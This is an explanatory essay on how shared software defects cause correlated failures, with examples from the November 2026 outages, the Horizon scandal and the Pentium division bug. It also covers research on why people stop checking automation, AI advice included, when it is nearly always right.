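The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026 began with overloaded servers and grew as their work moved to other servers. Microsoft 365 includes the email service Exchange Online and the meeting and chat program Teams. Users reach their email through gateway servers. Microsoft's final report on the outage (Microsoft, 2026) attributes it to a Windows defect that made these servers stop responding under heavy load. At the time, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the Exchange gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft says this combination was within normal limits and would not have disrupted service without the defect.

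In a hypothetical case, the gateways normally run at 60% of their capacity. If 14% of them are out of service, the rest run at about 70%, which healthy servers can handle. But if a defect makes each server freeze at 65%, they will begin to freeze, each adding to the load on the others. Once 80% have stopped, the remaining fifth receive five times their usual load. Microsoft's system automatically redistributed traffic when capacity became unavailable. That normally keeps a service running when a few servers fail, but here the other servers had the same defect.

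EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026) reports, citing Microsoft's preliminary review, that nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was unavailable before the disruption and more than 80% of its servers were unresponsive at the worst point. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and, according to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026), reached 74 countries.

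As with CrowdStrike, the fault was months old. Microsoft had introduced it in a software fix for the gateways, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) reports that the company saw no problems for more than three months after it began installing the fix. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* adds that newer servers were more vulnerable than those in Microsoft's test labs.

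The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped nearly all departures in the United States for about five hours. Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026) reports that instability had spread across 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, blamed two incompatible types of router. It said that replacing a copper line with fibre had made the problem worse and that the result was a flood of messages. Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, put the flood at 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days.

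The FAA initially identified two possible sources, a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. If that is right, trouble at one or two remote sites disrupted control centres across the country. Because a shared network carried the disruption, controllers at those centres could hardly have told whether it had spread from a remote site or come from the failure of a shared component.

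The companies involved disagree about the cause. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a router made by Juniper Networks, which is owned by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). HPE replied that its device worked "exactly as it was configured" (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). HPE also says it does not make the router for which L3Harris has requested a software change. L3Harris says it had tested the network's equipment for years. An unnamed person familiar with the inquiry told the Washington Post that investigators had made no final determination, according to *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (EconoTimes, 2026). L3Harris and HPE could both be right, because two devices can each meet their own specification and still fail together if neither specification covers what the other device will send.

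An error can also spread from one company to another. On 16 November a software bug delayed some transactions at JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States. U.S. Bank said that its systems were not directly affected, but that transactions involving another institution could be late.

### Inherited defects

Most companies that sell AI products adapt another developer's base model, either with standing instructions or by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Neither method is likely to remove a mistake that the instructions or examples don't cover. For example, a base model might read micrograms as milligrams when a doctor abbreviates the unit in an unusual way. If a company fine-tuned that model on 5,000 hospital letters, none of which contained the abbreviation, its product would probably make the same mistake.

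A fine-tuned model is less certain to inherit a defect than copied code is, because fine-tuning changes the model's parameters and can accidentally remove an old defect or add a new one. A company would have to test for a particular defect to learn whether its model has it, and is unlikely to do so unless it already knows about the defect.

Defects like this are hard to recognise from scattered complaints. Suppose 20 companies sell products built on the model, each product handles 50,000 letters a month, and the misreading occurs once in 100,000 letters. Each company's customers will encounter the error about once every two months and will probably take it for a one-off mistake. Across all 20 products it will happen ten times a month, but nobody will see that unless someone collects the reports in one place. A hospital that buys two of these products to check one against the other gains little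 protection, since both may misread the same letter.

Repairs to the original do not automatically reach the products built on it. CrowdStrike had to prepare corrections for every Windows version of its own software from 7.11 onwards, because the field mismatch introduced in 7.11 remained in later versions. A company whose AI product uses a base model over the internet may receive the developer's repair without doing anything. A company that has downloaded its own copy must fetch the new model, adapt it again and repeat its tests, and it may prefer to leave a product alone while it seems to work.

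Adapting a product can also prevent its users from learning about faults through other people's experience. The defect behind the Microsoft 365 outage was specific to a configuration of Windows that Exchange Online used, so the many people who use standard Windows could not have found and reported it.

### A synchronised response: November 2026

Many organisations urgently had to apply the PHP fixes in late October 2026, when their security staff were already busy. AI models had made software flaws much quicker to find, and attackers could use similar models. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to repair flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, on top of 3,000 of its own staff. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that security teams don't always have time to test every update fully,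 because there are so many and attackers can exploit the known flaws in the meantime.

Microsoft 365, the FAA, several large banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages between 12 and 17 November, and many people feared a coordinated cyberattack. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee that the outages were separate and associated with "maintenance and technical changes". *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that officials at the hearing attributed the disruptions to routine maintenance and patching (installing software repairs). A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner was more specific, telling Forlini that botched repairs were linked to the outages at the NSA and the banks. Forlini also cites a Washington Sun report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same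 thing, and had said that AI was behind the repairs.

This explanation has the most support in the NSA's case. Clayton and several other sources traced the outage to the repair of PHP flaws, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The NSA's statement of 17 November mentions only "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance", but the two accounts are compatible, since organisations often install repairs during scheduled maintenance. People familiar with the network told DiMolfetta (2026) that it appeared to be working again by 20 November, in *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*.

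The evidence linking the banks to a faulty security repair is weaker. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug in hardware on its premises. That bug could have been a faulty security repair, but the link comes from Warner's office and the reported remarks to Congress.

Hurried repairs do not explain the other two outages well. L3Harris was replacing copper lines with fibre in a long programme that was more than 70% complete. Microsoft's defect came in a software fix, but the company had begun installing that fix in July, and maintenance, a shift in traffic and a busy time of day triggered the defect.

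Outside experts were divided. Arun Sundararajan of New York University (NYU) told ABC News (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026) that methods of detecting flaws had improved dramatically, but methods of correcting them had not sped up to match. Vasant Dhar, also at NYU, said that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond the fact that patches had caused outages.

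The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that each outage had a different cause. That may be true even if a rush of repairs contributed. Suppose that 50 large institutions each make ten changes a week to their systems, and that one change in a thousand causes a serious outage. The group will have one serious outage every two weeks. If all 50 start making a hundred changes a week, it will have five a week, or ten if the hurry also doubles the chance that a change goes wrong. Investigators would find a different bug each time and could truthfully report that the outages were unconnected, even though the rush had caused the increase.

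However, several outages in one week are weak evidence for this. Reporters were looking for technical failures after the ground stop, and a few hours of delayed payments might have attracted little attention a month earlier. Each organisation's record of what it changed before the failure, and why, would be better evidence. Based on what the organisations have said so far, the NSA's outage was probably part of a synchronised response, the banks' outages possibly were, and the other two probably were not.

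Organisations were not necessarily wrong to make the repairs without waiting. Steinhauer compares the repairs to closing a bridge to mend a crack, which is disruptive but better than letting the bridge collapse. An organisation that waits can learn from other people's faulty repairs, but attackers can exploit its own flaws in the meantime.

### The overlapping AI outages of 3 September 2026

Three AI services had also failed within a few hours of one another that September. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the times from the companies' status pages. Errors on Anthropic's Claude models began at about 13:23 UTC, and xAI's Grok models began failing at 13:30. OpenAI reported trouble with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex shortly before 15:00. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google had not acknowledged an incident.

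The AI companies had identified no common cause for the outages that day. The obvious possibility was that a supplier they shared had failed. Anthropic called its problem an "infrastructure issue" without naming an outside provider, and the public status pages of Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services and the network company Cloudflare showed no major incidents when journalists looked. The companies could still have shared a smaller supplier that publishes no status page. People who could not reach Claude or Grok might also have turned to ChatGPT and overloaded it, but this is speculation.

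Coincidence is harder to rule out than it seems, because the chance of an overlap depends heavily on what counts as an incident. For illustration, if each of the three services has one two-hour incident a week, at random and independently, all three will have an incident at the same moment about once in 45 years. If each has two four-hour incidents a week, this will happen about every 17 months. Minor errors on a few models are far more common than complete outages, so an overlap becomes less surprising as an observer counts more of them.

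Whether ChatGPT and Claude had failed for the same reason made little difference to anyone who needed an answer that day. A company that kept ChatGPT as a backup for Claude may have found both unavailable.

### Crashes and silent wrong answers

All of these outages were at least easy to notice. Computers stopped, flights stayed on the ground, and engineers began work within hours. A system that gives a plausible wrong answer can keep giving it for months, while other systems store and reuse it.

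The CrowdStrike fault could have gone unnoticed. If the memory beyond the end of the list had happened to hold a valid address, the sensor would have compared its pattern with unrelated data and carried on. Customers' computers would have kept running, so nobody would have had an obvious reason to investigate, but the sensor might have missed the attacks the new pattern was meant to detect.

Silent errors accumulate until someone discovers them. If a thousand hospitals each used the same AI system to summarise 500 letters a day, and it got a dose wrong in one letter out of 10,000, it would produce 50 wrong summaries a day, or an average of one per hospital every 20 days. If nobody noticed the pattern for six months, about 9,000 wrong summaries would be on file. Correcting the system would prevent new errors but leave the old ones in place among 90 million summaries. A hospital recovering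 from a crash, by contrast, can usually start again from correct records made before the crash.

Stored errors also weaken later checks. A pharmacist who doubts a dose may look it up in the patient's record and find the same figure, which came from the faulty summary. The match looks like confirmation from a second source. CrowdStrike's validator had a similar weakness because it checked each pattern against the same file that engineers had used to write the pattern.

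For this reason, it can be sensible to turn a silent failure into a visible one. During the November outages Workday, which provides personnel and payroll software, found that customers' live data had become inconsistent, apparently because of a problem in its disaster-recovery system, which is meant to protect data when the main system fails. EconoTimes reports, from a notice relayed by a university that uses the software, that Workday put all the live customer systems in the affected group into maintenance while it investigated. Customers temporarily lost access but were less likely to act on wrong data.

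A crash can be worse than a silent error. Many wrong answers are trivial, and people catch others before they do any harm. A thousand hospitals can cope with fifty wrong doses spread among them, but a crash at all of them on the same day uses up the spare beds and repair staff. However, the organisation responsible learns of a crash almost at once, while it learns of a wrong answer only if someone checks.

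## Why people stop checking a system that is nearly always right

Someone who catches a wrong answer can prevent harm and warn the system's other users, but people catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Psychologists have studied two causes. *Complacency* is reduced monitoring of automation that has proved reliable, as when a pharmacist doesn't open the patient's record to check a dose. The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even while looking for them. It can lead a pharmacist who does open the record to glance down the page and overlook the wrong figure.

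### Complacency in a flight simulator

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked 40 volunteers to fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The volunteers steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the gauges and dealt with most malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some volunteers the routine's reliability stayed constant, while for others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the volunteers with the constant routine were catching far fewer of the missed malfunctions than those with the variable one.

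An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes an experiment of this kind with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. The automated routine caught 14 of them at its high setting and nine at its low setting, and the volunteers had about ten seconds to notice each of the others. After 40 minutes, volunteers whose routine varied in reliability were catching more than 80% of what it missed, while those whose routine had constant reliability remained well below that. The experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group improved but still caught a smaller share of malfunctions than the variable group.

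Within the constant group, whether the routine caught 14 malfunctions or nine made no significant difference. People monitored poorly even when it missed nearly half, as long as it missed the same number every time. The researchers suspected that people form an opinion of a machine early on and then stop revising it. They also thought complacency could be a problem with automation that is 99% to 100% reliable, but they tested nothing above 87.5%. Even at that level, a volunteer had two failures to catch every ten minutes, whereas a hospital pharmacist might go months without seeing one.

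When the volunteers had only the gauges to watch, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. This suggests that complacency comes largely from competing demands, since people with several tasks attend to the ones that seem to need attention. Most people who check automated work have other tasks too, as did the 737 MAX crews whom Boeing expected to recognise a runaway stabiliser within seconds.

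A later meta-analysis combined 18 experiments to test whether it matters how much of a task people hand over. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise its finding that with more automation, people performed better and had less work while it functioned, but performed worse when it failed. This is called the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The trade-off was much stronger in experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. If that carries over to AI, a doctor should find it easier to recover from a faulty summary of test results than from a faulty drug recommendation.

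Few of the 18 experiments involved professionals in realistic settings. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator and found no such trade-off. Wickens and colleagues reply that a plant valve failed in that study while the automated procedures kept working, so the operators never had to catch an automation error. This objection seems fair, but it also means that the study didn't answer the question about professionals, which Wickens and colleagues accept is still open.

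### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search for targets in cluttered images, somewhat like the X-rays that airport baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that after a long run of images without a target, people give up each search sooner.

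In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the experiment with twenty volunteers, who looked for a tool, such as a hammer, among toys, fruit, birds and clothes. The volunteers pressed one key if they saw a tool and another if they did not. Unlike in the original experiment, half of them could also press a third key to reverse their previous answer.

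| Images containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

So in many of the misses, the volunteer had seen the tool but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect when people can correct themselves. That goes further than their evidence, because only ten people had the correction key, and those people's misses still rose from 4% to 10%.

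Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that the effect mattered much in radiology, where a reader spends 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while participants in their experiment spent under three seconds on each image. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe later tested for the effect in mammogram specialists. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the specialists missed 30% of cancers in their ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common. Hasty key presses are unlikely to explain this difference.

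People do even worse when targets are extremely rare. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players presumably also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so low expectations may not explain the whole gap.

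Mitroff and Biggs point out in *The ultra-rare-item effect* that one kind of target can be much rarer than targets in general. About 0.5% of screening mammograms show cancer, but one sign of it, a distortion in the structure of the breast, appears in fewer than 0.05%. The same could be true of AI output. A pharmacist who corrects a small mistake in it every day may see micrograms confused with milligrams only once in a career.

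Adding checkers doesn't always solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label data for AI systems, and found the prevalence effect both in individuals and in their combined judgments. Combining judgments usually reduced misses, but in one case where 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and adding judgments made the result worse. This can happen with a majority vote. If three people each independently miss 30% of targets, the vote misses about 22%, but if each misses 60%, it misses about 65%. Letting any one of the three raise the alarm would reduce that to about 22%, but would also cause more false alarms.

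### Doctors given wrong AI advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

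If the three flawed cases account for the whole gap, doctors scored about 28 points lower on those cases. Some of that loss comes from missing out on good advice. Every doctor in the comparison group had correct recommendations available, so even a doctor who spotted and ignored a wrong one would have been at a disadvantage. A trial needs a group without AI to separate this effect from the harm done by wrong advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that included a baseline without AI, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

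Experience partly protects people from accepting a system's errors. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

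Checking a finished draft also seems hard. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and asked doctors to review them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that the doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and were about as likely to notice that something was missing as that something was wrong.

One recent trial is more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* tested AMIE, a medical AI model from Google, with general cardiologists. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of its responses, many of them mild, such as assuming the patient's sex. The researchers found that cardiologists usually identified the fabrications and that using AMIE led to fewer errors overall. Because the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' reports, it presumably leaves out any fabrications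 they missed.

None of these studies measured how well people check a system that is wrong once in a thousand cases. In the two studies that used simulated or altered advice (the ChatGPT trial and the mammogram study), between 30% and 50% of the recommendations were wrong in the main part of the experiment. The prevalence effect suggests that doctors would catch a smaller share of errors in a more reliable system. But a doctor may take more care with a real patient than with a fictitious one.

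### Warnings, explanations and planted errors

Telling people which answers to doubt can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. The advice for three of the cases contained serious deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, plus a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Each recommendation's score was the average of ratings from three other AI models, so the warning can fail if those models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

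Explanations have a weaker record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* showed doctors a model's answer, then had them try the same case again with the model's reasoning. When the answer was misleading, the reasoning didn't help them correct the mistake. This may be because a language model can argue fluently for a wrong diagnosis.

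Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets in visual search, including making them slow down and having them work in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one improved detection, which was to add short bursts of searching in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. These bursts also increased false alarms.

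A hospital could plant known mistakes in the drafts its pharmacists review and tell them afterwards which ones they missed. It could then also estimate what share of errors they catch, at least for the kinds it planted. It would have to remove every planted error before the draft reached a patient, and pharmacists would spend time on drafts that serve no other purpose.

### How much of the improvement survives

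If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *c* is the share of wrong answers that people catch, the share that gets through is

uncaught errors = e × (1 − c)

Suppose developers cut a system's error rate from 1% to 0.1%, and the share of errors its users catch falls from 80% to 30%. The table gives the results for a million answers.

| | Errors | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, 80% caught | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
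| New system, 80% caught | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| New system, 30% caught | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| New system, nobody checks | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The new system makes a tenth as many mistakes as the old one, but uncaught errors fall only by about two-thirds, from 0.2% of answers to 0.07%. Even if everyone stopped checking, the rate of uncaught errors would still be half that of the old system.

A smaller improvement could make matters worse. In this example, the share of errors that people miss rises 3.5-fold, from 20% to 70%, so the error rate must fall by more than that factor for users to benefit. If developers had only halved the error rate, uncaught errors would have risen from 0.2% to 0.35%. The drop in the share of errors caught, from 80% to 30%, is invented, but the game players' results are even less favourable. If people caught 92% of errors at the old rate and 27% at the new one,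 uncaught errors would barely fall, from 0.08% to 0.073%.

Developers also learn less about the errors that remain. When errors fall tenfold, the number that users catch and could report falls about 27-fold, from 8,000 to 300. A developer who judged the system by complaints would greatly overestimate the improvement.

Checking less can be a sensible use of time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test of an AI reviewer in which checking every line of a financial brief takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking every line is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. At an error rate of 1%, the 27-minute check saves an average of six minutes.

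That calculation covers only one user. If a thousand firms relied on the same wrong figure, and one firm's check led to a correction in time for all of them, those 27 minutes would save an average of 6,000 minutes. No single firm has much reason to spend the time, but together the firms could easily afford to pay someone to check.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In Britain, both managers and courts trusted Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system for local branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran many of these branches. Software faults could make it look as though money was missing, and the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters based on Horizon's figures. *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a Ministry of Justice call for evidence, acknowledges that courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people on evidence that these faults had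 made false. Dillon, in *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal*, puts the number of wrongful convictions at over 900.

A system that is nearly always right can still provide poor evidence of wrongdoing. Suppose that 10,000 branches each submit 50 sets of accounts a year, and that the software wrongly reports a large shortfall in one set out of 10,000. That makes 50 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 100, a third of the shortfalls that investigators see are false, even though the software handles 99.99% of accounts correctly. Investigators look only at the accounts with shortfalls, where the software's errors are concentrated.

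A change in the law made computer errors harder to expose. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer's output as evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing this rule, and Parliament did so. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

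A defendant can rebut the presumption that a computer was working properly by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it worked. But a sub-postmaster could see the figures from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, for only one branch. The Post Office and its supplier held the signs of a wider problem, such as unexplained shortfalls at other branches or engineers' records of faults. People could also take each conviction as further proof that Horizon's figures were sound.

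The Ministry of Justice invited views on the presumption between January and April 2025. It suggested that any new rule should cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It did not commit to a particular replacement, but was wary of simply restoring section 69, which could now apply to everything from bank accounting software to emails and so affect a large number of prosecutions for fraud, sexual offences and driving offences. Probable Futures, a group of academics, replied that both the old rule and the presumption are outdated, because much of the software now used in criminal justice produces probabilities rather than records.

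The public inquiry into Horizon published the first volume of its final report, on the human cost, in July 2025. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argued afterwards that the law needed urgent reform. The dispute has since widened to Capture, an older Post Office accounting program. Flinders (2026) reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that in June 2026 an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that convictions based on Capture were unsafe, and criticised its objections to appeals. Branches used Capture in the 1990s, when section 69 still required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly. If those convictions are unsafe, that requirement did not prevent them.

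## Why testing cannot show that a rare error is absent

A computer fault that causes one failure in a million uses will probably not show up in half a million tests. Testers need several million well-chosen tests to rule it out with reasonable confidence.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose a program fails on a share *p* of its uses, and testers run it *n* times on inputs drawn at random from real use. The chance that every test passes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a value of *p* if it would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

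(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small, and e⁻³ is about 0.05. Three million clean tests therefore support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the program fails no more than once in a million uses. For 99% confidence, testers need 4.6 million. If one test fails, they need about 4.7 million even for 95%.

The figure 3/n is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far below it. A program that fails once in ten million uses would pass all three million tests about 74% of the time, so passing them all does little to distinguish it from a perfect program.

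The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If testers leave twins out of their sample, they will not discover that the hospital program confuses twins, even after three million clean tests. Testers must also be able to recognise a wrong answer. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, note that judging an answer often takes much longer than producing it. At one minute each, checking three million summaries of hospital letters would take one person about 25 working years.

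A hospital manager may prefer to know how long the software will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answer this with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. They consider an observer who initially regards every hourly failure rate as equally likely. After *t* hours without a failure, the observer gives each rate λ a weight proportional to e^(−λt), the chance that a program with that rate would have run cleanly for so long. Averaging over all the rates, the chance of surviving another *s* hours is

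t / (t + s)

When *s* equals *t*, this probability is one half. After a thousand hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another thousand without failure, a 10% chance of another 9,000, and a 0.1% chance of another million. Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting belief is "rather unrealistic", since few engineers know so little about their own product. But they find that other statistical approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten, unless the observer starts with extremely strong beliefs.

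### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems to occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. (This implies that each aircraft flies about nine hours a day.) Roughly 27,000 airliners were in service in 2021. At the same rate of use, they would have one failure every 11 years if each carried one system that only just met the target. With ten such systems on each aircraft, there would be almost one failure a year, so the target is not excessive.

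By the 3/n rule, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to support a claim of at most one failure per billion hours. That would take about 342,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers running at once. Butler and Finelli of NASA consider a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this target would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure.

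Testers can sometimes run a program faster than real time. In Butler and Finelli's example, a program that receives one input a day would need only about 16 months of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. But a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second and usually needs most of its computer's capacity, so testers can speed up its tests only a little.

The main standard for airliner software, DO-178, tells developers how to write, check and document the software. It sets no numerical limit on software errors because its drafters did not trust the available methods of estimating them. Littlewood and Strigini object that regulators require a very low failure rate but accept evidence that cannot show the software achieves it.

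Testing works well for modest targets. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency had to fail no more than once in a thousand demands, and testers eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. By the 3/n rule, that would take about 3,000 demands without a failure. The target was acceptable because the reactor also had a hard-wired backup. A separately written program might also work as a backup if it failed on different occasions.

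### Why debugging slows down

Testers normally repair each fault they find and continue testing, so the program improves as they work. But they tend to find the faults that cause failures most often first. Each repair therefore prevents fewer failures than the last, and the next fault takes longer to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini illustrate the diminishing returns of testing with data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, they estimated that the system would run for an average of 289 units of time before failing again. After 130, the estimate was 1,054 units. Total testing time had risen almost twelvefold, from 6,380 units to 74,364, but the estimate had risen less than fourfold.

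A 1984 study by Adams of some large software systems found that about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. A tester with one computer has almost no chance of finding such a fault, but if 100,000 customers run the software continuously, each of these faults will cause errors about 20 times a year. If the software contains 300 such faults, each customer will have a failure about once in 17 years. The supplier's customers together will have about 16 a day, nearly all of which will look unrelated.

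Predicting reliability from a program's rate of improvement, as some engineers have hoped to do, can still require impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program from an earlier experiment. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, it would reach the target for a ten-hour flight after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

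A repair can also introduce a new fault. Tests passed before the repair are then weak evidence that the system is reliable, unless the developer can show that the change affects nothing else. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems eventually stop improving, because a repair is as likely to make them worse as better.

### The Pentium division fault

The same fault can be very rare for one user and common for another. The Pentium processor, which Intel began selling in 1993, divided numbers using a table of 2,048 entries that supplied one digit of the answer at each step. Five entries held 0 instead of 2, and if a calculation reached one of them, the rest of the answer could be wrong. Reaching one required an unlikely pattern of digits several steps in a row, so it happened in only about one in nine billion divisions of random numbers.

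Intel attributed the missing entries in the Pentium's division table to a faulty script. *Intel's $475 million error*, whose author examined the chip under a microscope, argues that the engineers had drawn one boundary of the table in the wrong place. Deliberate tests could miss the fault because testers will not write a test for a table entry they believe a program can never reach, as Pratt explains in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (1995). Random tests had a better chance of finding it, but they would have needed billions of divisions. According to *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018), the makers of the mathematical software Mathematica found no natural occurrence of the fault in their large collection of routine tests.

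Intel's own testers found the fault in May 1994, and a mathematician, Thomas Nicely, found it independently that October. Intel said that an average spreadsheet user would encounter it once every 27,000 years. In December, IBM Research (1994) estimated once every 24 days, and IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip.

Intel assumed 1,000 divisions a day and treated all numbers as equally likely. IBM assumed 4.2 million divisions a day, based on 15 minutes of calculation at nearly 4,700 divisions a second. IBM also noticed that ordinary arithmetic often produces risky numbers. For example, a computer's result for 4.1 − 1.1 is very slightly different from 3, and its binary form contains a long run of ones that can lead to a faulty table entry. IBM estimated that one divisor in 1,000 was risky and that dividing by a risky divisor would produce an error for one number in 100,000, or one error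 in 100 million divisions overall.

Combining the two sets of assumptions shows how much each one matters:

| Chance of error per division | 1,000 divisions a day (Intel) | 4.2 million divisions a day (IBM) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9 billion (Intel) | About 25,000 years between errors | About 6 years |
| 1 in 100 million (IBM) | About 270 years | 24 days |

(Intel's published figure of 27,000 years differs slightly because these inputs are rounded.) The two companies disagreed by a factor of 90 about the chance of an error in each division, but by a factor of 4,200 about how many divisions people did. In a statement reproduced by MathWorks, Intel credited its estimate to "extensive engineering tests", but the estimate depended mostly on an assumption about spreadsheet users.

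Pratt found an even wider range of error rates. With random numbers at ordinary precision, the Pentium made one error in 40 billion divisions. With whole numbers below 100, each reduced by one millionth, it made a noticeable error in one division out of 400. Neither rate is typical, but a user whose work involved numbers of the second kind could not have relied on an average for everyone else.

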